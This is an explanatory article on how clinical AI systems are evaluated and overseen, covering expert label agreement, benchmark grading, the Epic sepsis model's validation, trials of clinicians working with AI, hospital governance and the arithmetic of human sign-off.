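A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two readers each judge 100 images:

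| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Reader A: negative | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 85 of the 100 images, so observed agreement is 0.85. Reader A calls 28% of the images positive and Reader B calls 27% positive. If they made those calls independently, they would both say "positive" on 0.28 × 0.27, or 7.56%, of the images and both say "negative" on 0.72 × 0.73, or 52.56%. Chance agreement is the sum of these, about 0.601, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.62.

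Kappa also depends on how common positive cases are. If the readers had agreed on 2 positives and 83 negatives, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 85% of the images. But chance agreement would have been about 0.83, and kappa would have fallen to 0.13. A developer should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

Two common variations are weighted kappa, which gives less weight to disagreements between neighboring grades on an ordered scale than to those between distant grades, and Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two readers. In the knee study, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.181 for the five grades and 0.381 when the researchers reduced them to two categories. Although 84% of the readers' grades fell within one step of each other, a single step could separate a healthy knee from a doubtful one.

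Disagreement between experts limits what an accuracy test can show. If each of the 100 images in the example has a true answer, at least one of the two readers must be wrong on each of the 15 disputed images, so one of them is wrong on at least eight. If the developer used that reader's labels as the reference standard, a system that was always right would score at most 92%, and a system that had learned the reader's habits could score higher.

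Gitau similarly points out that a system with a reported accuracy of 94% may not match clinical reality 94% of the time. Suppose that 5 of every 100 labels are wrong. A system that scores 94% disagrees with six labels. If it is right about all five wrong labels, its only error is the sixth, and its true accuracy is 99%. If it has repeated all five errors and made six of its own, its true accuracy is 89%. A lead of two or three points on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that a system is more accurate than its competitor.

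For this reason, Gitau wants developers to publish agreement statistics with any accuracy claim. The EU AI Act requires high-quality data for high-risk systems, but he notes that it does not define quality for cases where experts reasonably disagree about a label.

### When annotators see the AI's answer

Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce, so some developers have people without medical training label images with help from AI. The knee study tested how this affects the labels. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students aged 15 to 18 judged the same 50 X-rays in two sessions 28 days apart, one with an AI assistant and one without, in random order. In the AI session, each student first recorded a diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer, its confidence and a heat map of the image, and could change the diagnosis.

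The X-rays came from a public repository with its own labels, and the AI was trained on other images from that repository. The researchers wanted an assistant that was plausible but often wrong, so they chose 50 images on which it matched the repository's label only 35 times. Measured against those labels, the students were right 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with AI, a statistically significant gain. After seeing the AI's answer, they reversed 243 of their 2,550 diagnoses, 184 toward the repository's label and 59 away from it.

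The repository's labels were a poor way to judge an AI trained on the same repository. If its graders had tended to call early arthritis healthy, the AI could have learned to do the same. Scoring against those labels would then have rewarded students for repeating the AI's error and penalized those who spotted the arthritis. The researchers needed a separate panel, whose members had seen neither the labels nor the AI's answers, to find out whether the gain depended on who had set the correct answers.

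The gain was smaller by the panel's standard. On the 27 images that the panel considered clearly healthy or clearly diseased, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful images. On those, the students switched to the repository's label 116 times and away from it 26 times, although the panel thought neither answer was clearly right.

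Part of the change came from using fewer images, since there was also no significant gain on the 27 clear ones under the repository's labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore rescored all 50 images, counting the doubtful knees first as healthy and then as diseased. They found no significant gain either way, so the smaller sample cannot fully explain the change.

The AI may still have been useful. Arthritis was present in 21 of the 27 clear images, so a student who always answered "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance, and it rose from 76.4% to 81.0%. That gain is almost as large as the original one, but specificity, which makes up half of balanced accuracy, was measured on only six healthy knees.

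The panel's grades were not necessarily closer to the truth either. Its members agreed poorly with one another and gave higher grades on average than the repository's graders had. The researchers found no sign that the AI was especially likely to match the repository's grades on disputed images, so they could not confirm that it had learned the repository's errors. Their data support the narrower conclusion that the apparent value of AI help can change when different experts define the right answers.

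The choice of experts also affected how often the students seemed to accept bad advice. They ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of cases by the repository's labels and 7.8% by the panel's. Leaving out the doubtful images explains about half of that difference. Researchers measuring automation bias among clinicians face the same problem, because they must know the AI was wrong to count its answer as wrongly accepted.

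Developers can limit the influence of AI by having annotators answer before they see its suggestion, and by keeping that first answer. In the knee study, the first answers in the AI session were as accurate as the answers students gave without AI. Using experts who never see the AI's output is safer still for the reference standard in a final test.

### Grading free-text answers

A treatment plan or a reply to a patient can be good in many ways, so experts can write a rubric instead of a single correct answer. The rubric lists what a good answer should include or avoid. For a message about sudden chest pain, a physician might require that the reply avoid technical language and tell the person to call an ambulance.

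HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this method on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that each conversation has its own physician-written rubric and that the model must give the best possible response to the user's last message.

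A rubric allows partial credit and shows which criteria an answer failed to meet, but it covers only what its writers thought to include. A reply that contains a made-up drug interaction may lose no points if no criterion covers it. The choice of conversations also affects the score. OpenAI produced them partly with software and partly by having people try to make models fail, and it selected difficult ones, so a model that scores 60% would not necessarily give poor answers to 40% of ordinary questions.

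Physicians cannot check every answer from every new model against the rubric, so researchers often use another language model as the grader. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, object that such graders can be inconsistent and may favor their own answers. For their own test of 2,005 decisions in cancer care, they wrote a conventional program that grades answers by fixed rules.

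The program first checks whether the model made the right kind of decision, such as recommending a next step or asking for a missing test result. If the model should have asked for information, the program compares its requests with the expected list, using a dictionary of synonyms. If it should have chosen a next step, the program checks that its answer shares enough words with the expected answer and does not reverse the meaning. It then marks the answer correct, partial or incorrect. The same answer always gets the same mark, but a good answer in unusual wording could lose credit.

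Two oncologists checked a sample of these marks. Each reviewed 125, including 25 that both saw. They gave a definite opinion in 245 of the 250 reviews and endorsed the mark in 228. They agreed on 22 of the 25 shared marks, with a weighted kappa of 0.757. The program's kappa with each oncologist was higher, at 0.939 and 0.790. By this measure, replacing the program with a second oncologist would not have made the marking more consistent.

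Both oncologists could see the program's mark before they gave their own. It is easier to approve a mark than to reach the same one independently, so the agreement figures are probably too high. A stricter check would have had the oncologists grade the answers before seeing the program's marks.

The two oncologists disagreed with each other three times. Each time, the program had marked an answer partial, and one oncologist accepted that while the other thought it deserved full credit. These disagreements also matter for the study's main result, that none of nine leading models gave a fully correct answer to 845 of the questions (42%). All nine models received partial credit on 481 of those questions, so a more lenient examiner might have reported a smaller number. Most of the partial answers had little in common with the expected ones, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1, but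 the same program produced that score.

Experts can make a test more useful by separating kinds of error. GPT-5.5 did about as well overall on the guideline questions as four of the other models, but on 20.6% of the questions it acted without needed information or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The rate for seven of the nine models was between 4.2% and 7.7%. A hospital that saw only the total scores could not have known which of these similarly ranked models was more likely to act too soon.

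The expected answers needed checking too, especially because a language model had helped write the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines. Two other oncologists, who saw none of the models' responses, reviewed the expected answers to 80 of the 845 unsolved questions. Both judged the expected answer wrong for two questions, and at least one did for three. This is good evidence for the expected answers to the guideline questions, but weak evidence for those to the other 419 questions, which came from published reports of colorectal cancer cases, because the sample included only three of them.

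For the case-report questions, the expected answer was the treatment the patient received. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the program could mark a model wrong for recommending standard care. That may help explain why all nine models fell short on 66% of these questions, compared with 36% of the guideline questions. A doctor's past decision, like health spending, is easy to find in the record but not always a good measure of what the patient needed.

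## Testing a system before clinicians rely on it

Once experts have settled the correct answers, a developer can score an AI system against them. That score measures only the software's performance. Later tests examine what clinicians do with the output, whether the system works on a particular hospital's data, and whether patients do better. The table lists the stages in their usual order, though many products reach patients without going through all of them.

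| Stage | Who judges | What they measure | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on stored cases | The developer or outside researchers | Accuracy against the reference standard | Inputs that arrive too late to be useful; differences between hospitals |
| Study of clinicians with and without the AI | Expert graders who do not know which answers had AI help | Accuracy and time | Interruptions, incomplete records, effects on patients |
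| Silent trial | The hospital's clinicians and data staff | Local accuracy, number of alerts, faults in the data feed | How clinicians respond to the output |
| Limited live use | A clinical lead on the chosen wards | Use, overrides, workload, reported errors | Rare harms; improvements that would have happened anyway |
| Randomized trial | Independent reviewers who do not know which patients had AI-assisted care | Patient outcomes | Rare harms; other settings; later versions of the system |
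| Monitoring | The hospital's AI committee | Changes in accuracy, alerts, overrides and harm | Missed cases that nobody looks for |

### Stored cases and the Epic sepsis model

A test on stored cases is quick, puts no patient at risk and can cover tens of thousands of people. The main danger is that the system scores well by using information that arrived too late to help clinicians. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a sepsis model that uses the order as an input can score well just by flagging the same patients as the doctor.

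The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, used antibiotics in this way. Wong and colleagues give this as one likely reason it did worse in outside tests than in Epic's own. They also point out that Epic had compared the scores with labels not based on clinical criteria, and that the model transferred poorly between hospitals.

The best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model came from the University of Michigan in 2021 and covered 27,697 patients, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers disregarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had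 sepsis, and it missed 67% of sepsis cases.

Later work supported the explanation about timing. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarizes Kamran and colleagues' study of 77,582 patients. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and lower when they counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment. The model also did worse at centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

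Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a weighted sum of items from the record, as the first version did. Each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs.

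Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four health systems, on 227,091 patient encounters. The hospitals kept the first version running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

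The second version does not seem to depend on clinicians acting first. When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for sepsis), its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

The study judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition Epic had used to train the second version, and this may have widened the gap between them. It also left out patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means the model caught about 42% of all cases there, not the 60% a hospital might expect. Doctors had probably recognized many of the excluded patients without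 its help.

Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count successes. The median Michigan patient had 93 scores, and in the main analysis a single high score before sepsis counted as a success, even if it came days earlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many validation studies count by patient like this. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether each high score came within four hours of sepsis, sensitivity fell to 25–44% and only 2–4% of the high scores were correct, and these are the figures a nurse needs when deciding whether to call a doctor right away.

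All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients, yet the score needed to catch 60% of cases still ranged from 14 to 37. Local tuning therefore does not replace local validation. An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that decision support models benefit from both, and that the poor results pooled in a recent meta-analysis came largely from the company's first-generation models. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations still used the original sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 used the new one.

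Some models do perform well outside the health system that developed them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC there ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, which Summa could not have known without testing the model.

### Why the AI's accuracy does not predict the team's

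Suppose a clinician working alone is right about 75 of 100 cases and an AI system is right about 90. They might divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 69 | 6 |
| Clinician wrong | 21 | 4 |

If the clinician sees the AI's answers and always chooses the better answer, the team gets 96 cases right. If the clinician always copies the AI, the team gets 90 right, and if the clinician always makes the wrong choice, the team gets 69 right. The AI's 90% accuracy is compatible with any of these results, because they depend on what the clinician does in the 27 cases where only the clinician or only the AI is right.

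*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the early trial in which GPT-4 alone did far better than physicians using it. In late 2023, the physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The graders did not know who had used AI.

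After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. GPT-4's solo score of 92% comes from only three runs through the cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 used such tools less than once a month, so some may have received worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did.

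A similar result was found in radiology, where poor prompts can't be the cause because the software reads the image without one. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, but on average they were no more accurate with its help. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose laboratory did the work, said the radiologists had given the AI's output too little weight.

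In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve how physicians and AI work together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. The trial used the same six cases and scoring scheme as Goh and colleagues. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

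Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 85% when they saw the AI's output first, and 82% when they used it as a second opinion. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

The trial had no separate group without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI's. The AI-first group's ten-point advantage is therefore a difference between randomized groups, but the seven-point gain from a second opinion is a change in the same people's scores after they saw the AI's answers. Having a second chance to think may have raised their scores even without the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second-opinion group's scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

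Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2023 trial to their workflow, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test their system against an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians were also more used to AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

In the second-opinion design, the physician's answers influenced the AI even though the researchers had told it to ignore them while forming its own view. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. This influence makes a second opinion less useful. A hospital could avoid it by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

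Written cases also give the physician all the facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians had to find the facts themselves. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from a set of 40 difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider.

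The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was on their list in 74.6% of consultations with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. They ranked it first in 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The benefit seemed to come from the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did slightly worse with the assistant. The researchers treat that pattern as something to test in later studies, because they measured difficulty partly from the same results.

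The study also measured how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant, using errors that arose naturally rather than wrong advice planted on purpose. The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of those (57%). The assistant also ran in the comparison consultations, where doctors couldn't see its output. Its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctor made the same mistake in 19 (40%). Difficult cases can lead doctors and software to the same mistake, so only the excess over 40% could reflect overreliance on the assistant, and that excess was not statistically significant.

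The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations, yet the doctors who used it improved by 12 points. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, and the physicians who used it improved by two points. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but a hospital that ranked the two products by how accurate they were on their own would have chosen the one that helped its users less.

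The choice of comparison group may account for part of the 12 points, because the Spanish doctors without AI could not look anything up. The study's listed affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. In a larger study, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment strategies for stored cases. The physicians scored 53.4 out of 100 unaided, 61.1 with a tool that searched a medical knowledge base, and 66.3 with an AI system that used the same knowledge base. Search alone therefore provided more than half of the AI system's gain over unaided work.

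Even with the AI's help, the lung cancer physicians scored 19 points lower than the system alone. The scores measure how many of an expert panel's requirements a strategy covered, so software that lists every consideration has an advantage over a doctor who writes down only the main ones. Some authors worked for the developer.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that studies should compare physicians who use AI with physicians who do not, and that contests between AI and physicians reveal little about clinical usefulness. The first comparison should take priority, but the AI's performance alone is still worth measuring. Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' performance, and GPT-4's solo score showed that the physicians had access to better answers than the ones they gave.

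### Silent trials and limited live use

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the system to live patient data but does not show its outputs to the treating clinicians. Staff keep the software version and alert threshold unchanged, and record every output with its time. Later, clinicians establish what happened to each patient and compare it with the outputs. This can reveal problems that don't show up in a stored dataset, such as laboratory results that reach the software an hour late. In one such trial, researchers found they had to reset the threshold of Google's mammogram reader at British screening sites.

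Testing the system silently also keeps it from influencing its own results. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. A live alert may prompt a doctor to do both, making the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. Prompt treatment may also prevent organ failure, so that a useful alert looks false. The second Epic model was sending live alerts while Wong and colleagues tested it. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that the alerts did not greatly distort the count, although the two effects could have partly canceled out.

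A silent trial has to run long enough to include many patients with the condition. With only the 18 sepsis cases in the earlier MetroHealth example, a model that caught 11 could plausibly have a true sensitivity anywhere from 39% to 80%. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about five points, MetroHealth would need roughly 400 cases, which would take about 22,000 encounters to collect.

Generative tools are harder to test silently. An alert is right or wrong, but an expert has to read and judge each paragraph of advice. A chatbot's later answers also depend on the user's replies, so a silent test covers only part of the conversation. Silent testing can still be a useful first step. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives the example of PEACH, a silently tested chatbot for care before and after surgery that draws on 35 hospital protocols.

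Next, the hospital can switch the system on for a few wards or clinics. During the period covered by the 2021 evaluation, Michigan calculated sepsis scores for all adult inpatients but sent alerts on only two units. At this stage a clinical lead can find out whether the alert reaches someone who can act on it, how much time it takes, and why staff override it. The Digital Medicine Society estimates that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, often because the tool does not fit the way staff work.

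Pilots are weak evidence that a system helps patients. The wards that volunteer often have enthusiastic staff, and care may have been improving anyway. A hospital needs a comparison group to separate the AI's effect from these other factors.

### A randomized trial in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how a generative system affected patient outcomes in ordinary practice. The trial ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the AI and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers rather than patients because an officer who used the AI with one patient might apply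 what they learned to a patient assigned to care without it.

The system used OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked inside the electronic record. As the officer typed, it automatically checked the notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Red meant a critical concern. The officer could follow the advice or ignore it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or coming to harm through a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research staff telephoned each patient on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group the patient was in. Two members of a panel of six family physicians then judged each possible failure independently, and a third decided if they could not agree.

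Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The mix of clinics differed greatly between the groups, and one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group but only 24 to the control group. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the estimate instead favored AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data were consistent with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

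The AI group produced better notes. Among the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But officers could copy the AI's text into the record, so better notes do not prove that the officers thought more carefully about the patient.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4%. Some officers may have known things about the patient they had not recorded. Still, these figures suggest that much good advice never reached the patient, which may help explain why the AI had so little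 effect on outcomes. Another reason is that about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

The trial supports a narrower claim than Agweyu and colleagues' description of the system as safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would have required more than 100,000 patients. The trial also tested only one version of one model, in a network that already audited its care closely. Clinics with weaker care might benefit more from the system, or their staff might be less able to recognize its bad advice.

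### How a hospital can arrange the work

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI in medical care. Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* interviews the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen about it. He says hospitals would need multidisciplinary committees and would have to test and monitor their systems continually, more often where the risk to patients is greater. They would track accuracy, errors, harm and bias across groups of patients. Hospitals should also tell patients, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care.

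The guidance was not an accreditation requirement when it appeared, but Cohen sees it as a sign that the Joint Commission may be moving toward one. Hospitals would then have a strong reason to comply, since they rely on accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid.

A hospital committee considering a sepsis alert might include doctors, nurses, data specialists and patient safety staff. The committee decides whether to adopt the alert, but it meets too rarely to run it. One named clinician, perhaps an emergency physician, should therefore be responsible for the alert and have paid time to review its results and handle complaints.

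The committee should set its acceptance thresholds before it sees the silent trial's results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the product achieves. For example, it might require a sensitivity of at least 60% and at least one correct alert in five. In the study by Wong and colleagues, three of the four health systems would have met that standard. Michigan would have failed, because only 13% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan could then have raised the alert threshold and missed more cases, limited the alert to certain wards, or declined to use it. The committee also needs a limit on the number of alerts. It could stay within that limit by silencing repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours, as Wong and colleagues simulated.

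After launch, the owner watches for drift, a change in the system's performance as patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Some signs are easy to track each week, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert, the share of alerts that staff override, and missing data. Missed cases take more effort to find because someone has to look for sepsis among patients who never triggered an alert. Known weaknesses can help the owner decide when to retest the system. For example, the first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients, so a hospital that still uses it should retest it after opening a cancer ward.

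The hospital should also retest the system after an update, ideally on a fixed set of its own past cases and then in a short silent run. The contract needs to require the developer to announce changes, because a language model on the developer's servers can change without the hospital doing anything. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different answers to the same case, so testers should run each case several times. They should also check who can see the output. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the AI, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it.

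Finally, someone must be able to switch the system off. The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a pause. The researchers had to report any death to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. In a hospital, the named owner should be able to suspend the alert at once, and the committee can decide later whether to restore it. Staff will need another way to screen for sepsis while the alert is off, and they should practice it in advance.

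### The cost for small hospitals

All of this takes money and skilled staff. People at large health systems have told Cohen that vetting a complex new algorithm and its introduction can cost $300,000 to $500,000. That is an informal estimate, and simple tools should cost less. But most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could not afford that much. Cohen fears that only patients near large academic centers would then benefit from medical AI. The hospitals without it might be those with the fewest specialists, where AI could help most.

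Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a system quickly. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, a hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need more than two years to collect the 400 cases required to measure sensitivity with reasonable precision, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

Hospitals could share the work of testing. Cohen considers it wasteful for them to repeat the same evaluation without sharing what they learn. If 20 similar hospitals split the cost of a $400,000 evaluation, each would pay $20,000, and together they would collect cases 20 times as fast as one hospital alone. The Biden administration favored private "assurance labs" that would test products for hospitals to agreed standards. Cohen says the Trump administration accepts that there is a problem but dislikes this solution, and had not yet fully set out its own.

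Shared testing can answer the most expensive questions, such as whether the model can predict sepsis before doctors act and whether clinicians make better decisions with it. Each hospital would still have to check that its data reach the software correctly, choose an alert threshold, which may differ between hospitals, and count the alerts. A few weeks of silent running would be enough to start on these tasks, even if they produced too few sepsis cases to measure sensitivity well.

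A hospital can also match its testing effort to the risk, as the guidance proposes for monitoring. A tool that suggests billing codes needs less scrutiny than a sepsis alert. This helps small hospitals only up to a point, because their sepsis alerts can harm a patient as much as a large hospital's can. If a hospital cannot afford even the local checks, and no partner will do them, it has good reason to wait, because using the system untested would save the hospital money but put its patients at risk.

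## Reviewing each output before it reaches a patient

A system that has passed every test will still be wrong about some patients, so many hospitals ask a clinician to check each output before anyone acts on it. These checks vary widely. A radiologist may read a scan before seeing the software's output, while a family doctor may start from a note that software has already written.

### Who judges first

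A clinician who decides before seeing the AI's answer makes an independent first judgment. For example, a radiologist might record "no fracture" before the software marks a suspected fracture on the wrist. To settle the disagreement, the radiologist needs to know where the suspected fracture is and how confident the software is. This arrangement may improve the answer, but it cannot save much work because the clinician still does the whole task every time.

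Having the AI write a draft for the clinician to edit is usually quicker, and it is the normal arrangement for visit notes and replies to patients. The clinician then needs a source to check the draft against, such as the recording of the visit and the patient's record. Software can link each sentence in a draft to the part of the conversation that supports it, which makes invented statements easier to find. These links don't show what the draft left out, so the clinician has to remember the visit or go back through the transcript to notice omissions.

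The software can also run in the background and alert the clinician only when its answer differs from theirs. The clinician then needs to see exactly where the two answers conflict, the evidence for the conflict and how serious it is. They also need some sign that the check ran, because a blank screen could mean either agreement or a lost connection. The colored signals in the Kenyan trial came close to this arrangement.

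Alerting clinicians only when they disagree with the AI still interrupts them often. In the earlier example of 100 cases, exactly one of the two was right in 27, so there would be at least 27 alerts. Both were wrong in another four cases, and no alert would appear if they made the same mistake.

Little evidence shows which of these arrangements works best. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did only slightly better than those who answered first, and the trial did not test alerts that appear when the physician and the AI disagree. Until better trials exist, a hospital can reasonably choose by task. An independent first reading is worth the extra time when a missed finding could be fatal, but few doctors would write a full visit note to compare it with the software's.

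### How many errors a sign-off removes

Three numbers determine how many errors remain after review. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part of the formula counts errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches 30% of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs. Of 10,000 outputs, 500 start out wrong. The reviewer fixes 150 of these and leaves 350, but also spoils 95 of the 9,500 correct ones. That leaves 445 wrong outputs, or 4.45%, so review has reduced the number of errors by only about one-ninth.

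| AI error rate (e) | Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% | 4.45% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 1.45% |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 1.69% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.09% |

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 90% of its errors but also makes 1% of its correct answers wrong. Review then lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.45%, and about two-thirds of the remaining errors are ones the reviewer introduced. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate slightly, to 1.09%. Review reduces errors only when *ed* is greater than *(1 − e)f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct answers the reviewer makes wrong. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the software improves, unless reviewers also become less likely to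 change correct answers.

The formula counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who adds ten clumsy phrases and removes one tenfold overdose has increased the number of errors, even though patients are safer. The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on which outputs are wrong. Still, it explains why a signature is weak evidence of safety. The signature shows that someone approved the output, but a hospital has to know *d* and *f* to judge how far to rely on that approval.

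Both of the catch rates in the table are plausible. The lower one is plausible because physicians in one simulation missed errors that researchers had planted in draft messages. Review has done much better with older dictation software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, cites a study in which human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of 88%. But a generative model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas dictation software mishears words and often produces nonsense.

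### A physician who authorizes the plan later

Some developers have clinicians supervise a medical chatbot while the patient is using it. At Alan, a French health company, a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. A doctor therefore has to be available whenever a patient wants to talk. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests an alternative called asynchronous oversight, in which the AI interviews the patient and a physician reviews the case later.

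Their system was a version of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model for medical conversations. This "guardrailed" version may ask about symptoms and history but not give individual advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. Before the patient sees a reply, a second AI component checks it for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. When the interview ends, the system drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan.

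The physician sees the interview transcript, the note and the message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. They then either authorize the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician has decided.

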